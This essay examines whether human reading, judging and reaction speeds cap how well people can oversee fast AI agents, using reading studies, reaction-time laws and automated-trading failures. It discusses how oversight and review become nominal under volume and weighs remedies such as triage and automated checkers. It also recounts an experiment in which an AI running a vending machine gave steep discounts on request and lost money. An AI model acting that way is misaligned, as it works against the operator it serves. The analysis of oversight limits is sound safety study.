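# Human Reading Speed and Reaction Time as Limits on AI-Assisted Oversight

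## What oversight requires, and why the overseer's speed matters

Human oversight means that people watch what an AI system does, judge it, and can stop or correct it. Laws and company policies rely heavily on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and detect and address anomalies. The duties for high-risk systems now don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that rules of this kind presuppose reviewers who can scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is.

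People read, deliberate and react at rates that barely change, while AI systems act faster every year and in growing numbers. The overseer's speed may therefore limit what oversight can achieve, no matter how good the supporting software is.

### Agents, overseers and assistance

The problem is most serious with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and act through tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, while a simple chatbot only writes text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines agents by a loop in which the language model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and repeats. Software around the model turns its output into actions, and may include checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval.

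Gardhouse and colleagues open with a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude had to pick the stock, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. It found specialty drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month it had lost money. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and better oversight tools. Results in its own offices improved a lot, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

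The overseer is the person who has to catch problems like this. They must notice that the machine is losing money, understand why (the cubes cost more than they sell for), decide what to do, and act, ideally before Claude orders more cubes. All four steps have to happen in time. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people must recognise a dangerous process and act while effective intervention is still possible.

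*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an overseer can't rely only on testing an agent beforehand and inspecting its work afterwards. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, and reviewing finished outputs misses some kinds of error. Some mistakes are also hard or impossible to reverse by the time the output arrives. So the overseer has to do at least some of the judging while the agent runs.

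Assistance is any AI tool that helps the overseer with this, such as a summariser, a system that flags suspicious steps, or an automated checker that reviews actions in the person's place. A common form is a running list of the agent's steps with short summaries in between. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested such a display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* and found that users missed small errors with large effects. Having a person in the workflow is therefore little guarantee that errors will be caught. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the ways that person can be useless: they may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. An organisation can grant authority, but seeing too little and arriving too late have to do with human speed and are harder to fix.

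### Two limits

An overseer's throughput limit is the most material they can review properly in a given time. Suppose a teacher who can mark thirty essays in an evening receives three hundred. She is able to mark any one of them, and none needs a response within seconds, but by morning she will have either left most of them unread or skimmed them all.

A reaction-time limit is the shortest time in which an overseer can notice, understand and stop something. A driver who sees a wall and brakes may still hit it, even with nothing else to look at and a perfect understanding of the danger, because seeing, deciding and moving a foot take time.

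Throughput matters most for slow, cumulative harm, as with the metal cubes. Each sale cost little and there were weeks in which to step in, but nobody was looking at the accounts. Faster reflexes would not have helped. Reaction time matters most for fast, irreversible harm, such as a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account. Having plenty of free hours that week hardly helps an overseer if the whole event takes two seconds.

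In practice, insufficient throughput also lengthens reaction time. If ten hours of unread material is queued ahead of an alarming item, the overseer will respond to that item ten hours late, even though the response might take only a moment.

The car and the wall come from Wiener (1960), *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He wrote that "by the very slowness of our human actions" our effective control of our machines "may be nullified".

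Wiener granted that people might, in principle, eventually understand any part of a machine's behaviour, but argued that they could do so long after the machine had finished, when their criticism would be correct but useless. His argument did not require machines to be cleverer than people. The learning machines he had in mind played checkers, and could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play.

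Wiener also argued that an off switch is not enough, because human action depends on feedback. He compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he no longer senses his body's position. A person may have full power to stop a machine and still not know that it should be stopped until too late. His examples also include slow harm. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

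Wiener argues from examples, without measurements, and treats the two limits as a single problem of mismatched time scales. But his diagnosis has held up. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than thirty countries, for the finding that agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

### The argument, step by step

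Put as premises, the case for a human cap on oversight runs like this.

1. The rates at which people read, judge and react are roughly fixed.
2. The speed and number of AI systems grow.
3. Assistance, however good, must end in something that a person takes in.
4. So the share of AI activity that a person judges must shrink.

*Execution and Evaluation* gives the same idea as a fraction. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI and the demand for labour, V is the stock of human checking capacity, G is the number of items produced, and κ (kappa) is the human capacity that one item uses up. Machines can do some of the checking. For the rest, once the load exceeds the capacity, the share that people check is

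V / (κ × G)

A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and needs 15 minutes per item can check 160 items a week. If agents produce 1,600 items in that time, she checks 10% of them. A tool that halves her time per item raises the share to 20%, but it falls back to 10% once output doubles.

The fraction also shows a gap in the argument. Premise 3 guarantees only that κ stays above zero, since a person always has to take in something. But the share shrinks only if κ falls more slowly than G rises. If summaries got shorter as fast as agents multiplied, and lost nothing that mattered, one reviewer could keep up indefinitely. The argument therefore requires a stronger premise 3, that there is a minimum length below which a person reading an account of an agent's work is no longer judging what the agent did. Much of the disagreement about AI-assisted oversight is about whether that minimum exists and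 how long it is.

Each proposed remedy contradicts a different part of the argument. The bluntest is to hire more overseers, which raises V without changing each person's rate. This works for a while, but *Flow-by-Flow* assumes that review capacity is bounded and grows slowly, while the people submitting AI output can easily submit more. It concludes that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, though a reviewer can work through a temporary surge. Slowing an agent down contradicts premise 2, at least for that agent, because its operator chooses its speed.

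People who propose summaries accept that a person must take something in, but deny that there is a floor, or at least that anyone is near it. Those who propose automated checkers reject premise 3 outright, because the process can then end in a machine's verdict that no person reads. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that handing the judgement to an AI leaves it open to the same fabrications that the review was supposed to catch, while handing it to a person uses up the capacity that the AI was supposed to save. This dilemma is real but not conclusive, since a checker might make different mistakes from the agent it checks, or far fewer.

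Relying on pre-set limits, which are rules that block or pause a system without a human decision at that moment, also means rejecting premise 3, but in a different way. A person still judges the rule beforehand, rather than the action as it happens. Wiener came to a similar view, writing that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot step in, they had better be quite sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

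Triage, the practice of choosing a few cases for a person to look at, accepts all the premises, including that the share will shrink, but disputes that this is a problem. If the 10% that the reviewer sees contains nearly all the harmful items, leaving the other 90% unread does little harm. *Execution and Evaluation* supports a modest form of this reply, because its formula describes a capacity constraint, not how often the unchecked output is wrong. In their own picture of AI capability outgrowing human control, Sienicki and Sienicki similarly concede that a widening gap does not by itself establish that control is inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have margin to spare. The conclusion in line 4 is therefore alarming only with some further reason to think that the unjudged part contains serious harm that nothing else will catch.

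### How wide the gap is

Language models write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading, a person reads about 5.3 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a speed of 103 tokens a second for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. One such agent, writing without pause, produces text about 19 times as fast as one person can read it, and fifty produce it about 970 times as fast.

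The ratio is also rising. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 69 tokens a second for the September 2026 predecessor at the same maximum effort setting, or about 13 times a reader's pace. Anthropic claims a smaller gain between the two versions, of up to 30%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The company also sells a fast mode, at double the price per token, that can raise the speed by up to 2.5 times. If the newer version's measured speed rose by that full amount, a single agent would write at roughly 48 times its reader's pace.

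Artificial Analysis reports that the newer model needs 44.1 minutes of computing time to complete an average task in its main test suite. In that time, the model could write at most about 270,000 tokens, which would take a person about 14 hours to read.

These figures overstate the problem in some respects, because agents spend time waiting for their tools to respond, and much of what they write is intermediate working that no overseer would want to read in full. They understate it in another, because 240 words a minute is a pace for following prose, and checking whether a command or a calculation is correct takes longer. The ratio should therefore be read only as a comparison of raw volumes.

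Reaction time also matters because an agent that keeps running can do damage before the overseer finishes reading an alert. Just reading a forty-word alert takes ten seconds. In that time, the agent writes about a thousand more tokens, and a command that deletes a folder takes perhaps a dozen tokens.

### What this means for tools that strengthen people

One strategy for AI development is to build tools that make people more capable, rather than agents that act on their own, so that a person stays in charge. The argument above affects how much that is worth, because better tools improve the assistance but don't make the person read faster.

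Using AI only as a tool deals with most of the reaction-time limit. A tool that does nothing until somebody uses its output moves at that person's pace, so there is no runaway action to catch. The throughput limit remains. A programmer who asks for a thousand lines of code (say ten thousand tokens) can have them in under two minutes, but reading them at prose speed takes half an hour, before any thought about whether the code is right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the general point that generation can scale faster than the people authorised to accept its consequences. The programmer can accept the code unread, but then they are in charge of the tool in name only, and it differs little from an autonomous agent.

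*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, finds that the human role is shifting from producing results to verifying and steering. It also describes evaluations in which the papers were polished and the failures were visible only in the code and logs. Scientists who use these tools therefore have more papers to check, and must read the code and logs as well as the paper to check each one. Wiener held that effective control requires human understanding to develop *pari passu*, at an equal pace, with the machine's performance. Tools that strengthen people meet this condition only if they speed up understanding as much as output.

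## How fast people read, judge and react

Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. This figure is the average of 190 studies with 18,573 participants, reported in Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019). Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. The average is 260 for fiction, because its words are shorter, and 183 for reading aloud.

The average applies to relaxed reading. Brysbaert kept only studies in which healthy adults read ordinary text in their own language, for comprehension or for fun. He left out proofreading and studying for facts, the tasks closest to an overseer's. Most of the readers were university students, who tend to read faster. In one study that also tested other people, the students averaged 248 words a minute and the others 218. The averaging method matters much less. Brysbaert weighted every study equally,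 and weighting them by size or precision only changes the result to 242 or 247.

Reading to find mistakes can be much slower than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes older tests in which students had to spot a word that spoiled the sense of a short paragraph. They read easy paragraphs at about 309 words a minute. With college-level text, they read 212 words a minute on one test, while on another they read 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. These rates include the time spent marking answers, so they aren't pure reading speeds, but the slowest is little more than half the ordinary pace.

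Researchers often measure speech in bits of information instead of words. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a syllable that could have been any of 32 equally likely ones carries five bits. Coupé and colleagues applied this measure to 17 languages in 2019. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research centre (CNRS), gives a range of five to eight bits per syllable. People speak languages with more bits per syllable more slowly, so the languages convey information at similar rates, about 39 bits a second. At that rate, a speaker needs 7.8 syllables a second in a five-bit language and 4.9 in an eight-bit one.

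Estimates of how fast speech conveys information depend on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of only 13 bits a second at the level of words. The rate's constancy across languages is more informative than its exact value, since it suggests that languages adapt to a common human pace. Reading may be subject to the same pace, as *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that people's reading rate and their most efficient listening rate are highly similar. If so, much of the limit lies in understanding language, and a better screen can't do much to raise it.

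### Reaction times and Hick's law

Someone who only has to press a button when a light comes on needs roughly a quarter of a second. Choosing between several buttons takes longer. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick sat people in front of two to ten lamps, each with its own key, and lit the lamps in random order. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, a relationship now known as Hick's law:

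RT = a + b log2(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time for seeing and moving whatever the choice, and b is the extra time per bit of choice. The added 1 stands for the possibility that no lamp lights up, which the person also has to rule out. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds. With a set at 0.05 seconds for illustration:

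- For one lamp, RT = 0.05 + 0.2 × log2(2) = 0.25 seconds.
- For seven lamps, RT = 0.05 + 0.2 × log2(8) = 0.65 seconds.

Seven times as many options make the response only 2.6 times as slow. (The second result happens to match a 650-millisecond threshold from research on automated trading.)

Doubling the number of possible responses adds only about a fifth of a second to reaction time. But Hick's participants knew in advance which key matched each lamp, and never had to work out why a lamp had lit. Alerts about an AI agent rarely have a single correct response that the overseer already knows. People also respond to competing tasks one after another, and Zheng and Meister describe the delay before a person can start the second, called the psychological refractory period. Two simultaneous alarms therefore take longer to handle than one, however simple each is.

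### Taking back control of a car

Automated driving is a closer comparison, because drivers may be doing something else when the car signals them to take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies. On average, drivers first braked, steered or otherwise intervened about 2.7 seconds after the signal. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers were slower when they had been using a handheld device, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

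Drivers can react before they understand what is around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed people animated traffic for 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road and judge each car's speed relative to their own. Their accuracy about positions levelled off after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20. A driver who brakes at 2.7 seconds may therefore have only a rough idea of who is behind.

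At the 103 tokens a second measured for Claude Fable 5.2, an agent writes about 280 tokens before such a first movement and about 2,000 in 20 seconds. An overseer would probably need more than 20 seconds, because drivers have years of practice looking at roads, while an overseer may have to make sense of a log of unfamiliar commands.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses collect about a billion. The second figure comes mainly from the eye, where each colour-sensitive cone cell can transmit about 270 bits a second. Each eye has six million of these cells.

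A very good typist copies 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. Each character carries only about one bit of information, because English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess what comes next. The typist therefore handles about 10 bits a second. Small variations in how hard or how long the typist presses a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

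Typing might be slow only because fingers are, so Zheng and Meister also looked at memory contests. In Speed Cards, a contestant studies a shuffled deck and later recalls the order. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, so a perfect recall requires 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds, which works out at about 18 bits a second. These are some of their other results:

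| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a key when a lamp lights | about 5 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

Ten bits a second is therefore a rough centre for values that differ by a factor of ten. That spread hardly matters for the gap Zheng and Meister want to explain, which is a factor of a hundred million, but in oversight a factor of three can decide whether a reviewer keeps up. Their reading figure also looks high, because they derive it from typical eye movements. At Brysbaert's 238 words a minute, and with five characters a word as in the typing example, it would be about 20 bits a second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues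 (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They arrived at a lower figure, 3 to 4 bits a second, for the narrower ability to select and prioritise information.

The main published criticism is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. In a Comment summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for this unconscious control, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Standing, walking and recovering from a trip all require constant fine adjustment. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including such signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

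Meister says in Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he has seen no proven example of it. This is a better answer to people who think the brain unconsciously learns a great deal from what the eyes take in than to Sauerbrei, whose example is balance. The disagreement matters little for oversight, because both sides agree about deliberate tasks such as reading a log or deciding whether to allow a payment.

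### Why bits measure judgement badly

Bits per second measure how many possible outputs a person chooses among and how quickly, but not how much work each choice takes. Approving or rejecting an agent's action conveys at most one bit, whether the decision takes half a second or a week. Taken literally, a limit of 10 bits per second would let a reviewer give 36,000 yes-or-no verdicts an hour, which is too fast for anyone to trust them.

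Even a choice between two options can take a long time. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* uses the example of Hamlet, who spends a whole soliloquy on a binary choice. A more practical example is an agent changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a line of code that decides which invoices to pay. The change takes a second to read, but checking whether it is right could easily take an hour, because the reviewer may have to find every place that uses the result and ask the finance team what should happen to an invoice exactly on the limit.

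Expertise distorts the measure in the opposite direction. Xie and Alanwar note that chess masters remember positions as chunks, or familiar groups of pieces, where novices see only separate pieces. Anyone can hold about seven chunks in immediate memory, but a master's chunks contain more pieces. An experienced security engineer may likewise recognise a familiar attack at a glance in twenty lines that a beginner has to work through one by one.

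For careful work, the time people need to find real faults is a more useful measure. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed records from several hundred small programs whose developers had logged their reviews. Reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective, and code reviews at that pace caught more than half of the defects. Review speed made a difference even after the researchers allowed for the developers' ability.

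At about ten tokens a line, inspecting 200 lines an hour means reading 0.56 tokens a second, roughly a tenth of the speed of reading prose. At that rate, the thousand lines an agent can write in under two minutes would take five hours to inspect, and the inspector might still miss many defects. The developers in the study were checking their own programs, whereas someone inspecting an agent's code first has to work out what it is for.

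### How fixed the rates are

Human rates vary somewhat, although the case for a cap on oversight assumes that they barely change. According to The New York Times, a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers found that people typed 51 words a minute on average, while a small fraction reached 120 or more, about 2.4 times the average. Practice may not account for all of that difference.

People can also read somewhat faster than they usually do. Brysbaert cites experiments in which rewards made people read faster without much loss of comprehension, and a 1959 review by Guy Buswell that put the possible gain for college students at 100 to 300 words a minute. The much larger gains claimed by commercial speed-reading courses don't hold up. Brysbaert cites a 2016 review by Rayner and colleagues, which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding. Zheng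 and Meister report that comprehension already drops in speed readers who skim at up to 700 words a minute.

A screen can remove the need to move the eyes by showing words one after another in the same spot. The fastest reading with comprehension that a laboratory has confirmed using this method is no more than 800 words a minute, according to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*. This is 3.4 times the ordinary rate, but it is an upper limit under ideal conditions, and the method makes it hard to look back. A person checking a log has to look back constantly, for instance to see whether the file an agent is deleting is the one it copied earlier.

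Expertise probably helps most, because it reduces the time each item takes. But much of this advantage depends on the material being predictable. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down drastically when copying random letters, because they can no longer anticipate what comes next. Overseers are looking for what doesn't fit the pattern, so an expert who recognises known faults quickly may still need nearly as long as anyone else to understand a new one.

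So the assumption is roughly right, as long as "fixed" allows for a gain of two or three times. Such a gain is worth having and could be enough for a team that is only slightly behind. But a person can make it only once, while the measured writing speed of Anthropic's top Claude model rose by about half between September and November 2026.

Fatigue counteracts any gain. Reading speed seems to hold steady, since Brysbaert found no sign that people read faster in short tests than in long ones, but readers' attention to the text can decline over a session.

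### Whether a brain implant would help

A brain-computer interface records brain signals and turns them into commands or text, so the user doesn't need to type or speak. Elon Musk has said the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-computer interface company, is to create a high-bandwidth link that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". He thinks people have a bandwidth problem because their fingers are too slow.

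Zheng and Meister think Musk is mistaken about where the bottleneck is. A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feels able to have them all at once, but can only have them one at a time. Zheng and Meister call this feeling the Musk illusion, and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone can already carry. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that no amount of neural engineering may be able to overcome this limit.

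Their best evidence is from people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded. These contestants spend about as long inspecting the cube as they then spend solving it from memory. If people could think much faster than they could move their hands, the inspection should be far shorter. Meister concludes in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that, in general, people take in information at about the same rate as they put it out. The need to memorise the cube probably isn't what slows the inspection, because Speed Cards contestants take in information at a similar rate even though they have to remember it for five minutes instead of several seconds.

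Angle runs Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but he largely accepts that people make decisions slowly. He defends high data rates for the experiences they could restore. Someone who has lost their sight may want to see their children's faces again, and a spoken description is no substitute. Paradromics (2026) reports an information rate above 200 bits a second for its device, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The information rate measures how quickly and accurately the equipment decodes brain signals, and doesn't show that anyone can make decisions at that rate.

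Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, takes a middle position. An implant can record many signals, and software can extract meaningful states from some of them, but the person still has to confirm which ones they mean, because a word may be active in the brain and then rejected in favour of another. Jiang therefore expects real gains at first, from bypassing damaged nerves and predicting what a user wants to say, and smaller gains later. He also points out that all existing measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so it is still not known whether the brain forms plans faster than the body can express them.

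Current brain-computer interfaces are mostly slower than hands. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decodes attempted speech at 62 words a minute. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that the device reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second at pointing, compared with roughly 5 to 6 for a mouse. Better implants may close this gap.

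An overseer would gain little even then, because saying "stop" or pressing a button already takes only a fraction of a second. An implant could shorten that step, but not the 20 seconds it takes to understand the traffic or the five hours it takes to inspect the code. It could respond earlier only by acting on a signal the person had not yet confirmed, and the system would then stop or continue on an impulse the overseer might have rejected a moment later.

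## When machines act faster than people can respond: automated trading

For about two decades, machines have traded stocks faster than the people overseeing them can act, and their failures are documented in detail. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms accounted for 92% of American stock volume in 2019. Most of these programs are far simpler than AI agents, but when one goes wrong, somebody still has to notice, understand the problem and stop the program.

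### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

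The program at fault was a router. It took a customer's order, called a parent order, split it into smaller child orders, and sent those to the exchanges. It should have stopped once the child orders had bought or sold everything the customer asked for. The fault took nine years to build up:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
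2. In 2005 Knight moved the piece of code that counted how many shares the router had already traded. Power Peg needed that count in order to stop, and nobody tested whether it still worked.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

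On the eighth server, the flag still switched on Power Peg. Between 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails, about one a minute, that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't review them when they came in, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each one. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't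 own and would have to buy back.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But the account holding them combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen relied entirely on people. It raised no alarms and didn't show each account's limit, so whoever was watching had to know the limit already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate that morning.

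Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made matters worse, because the flag now switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

### Why 45 minutes was not enough

A person can press a button in a quarter of a second, and Knight's staff had more than ten thousand times that long to respond. They noticed the problem early, but they did not know its cause and had no rule for what to do until they found it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

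Disconnecting the router was a harder decision than it seems in hindsight, because the router carried at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares, and most of the customers' orders that morning were probably fine. Anyone who has to make that decision without a rule will want to know what is wrong first. Knight lost about $10 million on average for each minute it spent finding out, and it spread the fault to seven more servers by acting on a wrong diagnosis.

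An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anyone diagnosing the problem. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. Knight already had a system that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

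The unread emails were a different kind of failure, because nobody had the job of reading them. Staff had an hour and a half to do so, and since the emails reported the same error, reading one would have been enough. Neither reaction time nor reading speed was the obstacle.

Knight also had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

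### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's failure began inside one firm. The crash of 6 May 2010, often called the Flash Crash, came from the interaction of many traders and their programs, and it ended soon after a machine paused part of the market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the account given by the official inquiry, which the SEC ran with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In Eastern time, the events were:

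- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
- **2:32 to 2:45.** The program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price fell rapidly. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell at great speed, absorbed some of the selling at first.
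- **2:45:28.** Standing orders to buy had dwindled to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed, prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

The fund's program was dangerous because it set its pace by trading volume. It sold faster whenever other traders traded more, even if they were only passing contracts among themselves. The market also had little capacity to absorb so many contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who usually stand between buyers and sellers never held a combined net total of more than 6,000 contracts.

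Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini steadied. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Some securities traded at one penny, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

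Five seconds is long enough for a simple reaction, such as braking a car, but it is unlikely that anyone used the pause to work out what was happening to the American stock market. The pause could still have helped because of how it works.

Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. The exchange's system pauses trading when the latest price would start a chain of these orders that moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through. Trading then restarts at a single price set by an auction like the one that opens each trading day.

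While trading is paused, no new lower prices can set off more stop-loss orders. Buyers have time to return, and five seconds is ample for trading programs. The auction then matches the accumulated orders together, so sales no longer hit an almost empty market one by one. The pause breaks a loop between machines and lets other machines help the market recover. People made their judgements beforehand, when they chose the six points and the five seconds.

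The evidence that the pause ended the crash is mostly its timing, and prices that low might have attracted buyers anyway. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. This is a sensible worry, since traders would need time to decide what the news meant.

A five-second pause would have done almost nothing for Knight, because its router would have resumed the same error when the pause ended. Brief pauses work for problems that disappear once a feedback loop is broken, but a lasting fault requires a stop that holds until someone has found it.

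### Price jumps that last less than 1.5 seconds

Much shorter crashes are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched for crashes and spikes in American stock prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a crash whenever a stock's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was an equivalent rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or at least a dozen per trading day. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

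The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made an event rarer by the same factor. This pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter events. The change came near 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

Johnson and colleagues connect these thresholds with human limits. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice a cue and act on it. In their theory, people and machines both influence prices over longer periods, but only machines do below these thresholds. They suggest the threshold is lower for crashes because most traders own the shares, so they respond to a fall as quickly as they can but welcome a rise and don't need to hurry.

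Their model shows why an all-machine market might be jumpier. N traders repeatedly choose strategies by looking at the last m price movements, each recorded only as up or down. The model contains 2^(m+1) different strategies, and its behaviour depends on the number of strategies per trader:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

Suppose 1,000 traders each look back over 12 price movements. There are then 8,192 possible strategies, or about eight per trader (η ≈ 8), so few traders act alike. But a program that must respond in milliseconds has to be simple, so it uses less information. If the traders look back over only four movements, there are just 32 strategies (η ≈ 0.03), and an average of 31 traders crowd onto each one. Those traders buy or sell together, and the price moves sharply. Quadrupling the number of traders makes typical price swings four times as large in the crowded market, but only about twice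 as large in the uncrowded one.

The model correctly produces more abrupt jumps at shorter durations. The match with the chess player's response time is weaker evidence, because human response times range from a quarter of a second to many seconds, and almost any threshold in that range could have matched one of them. Johnson and colleagues also allow for other explanations, and say that choosing between them may require data on the identity of trades.

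Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, proposed a simpler cause, a single order large enough to make the price jump by itself. A person can place such an order, whereas only programs can send dozens of small orders within milliseconds. Of 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008, nearly 60% included a single order that moved the price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, one order moved it by the full 0.8%. This shows that such events don't require rapid feedback between programs, although a program may well have placed the large order. The trades had timestamps only to the nearest second, so the researchers had to space them evenly within each second.

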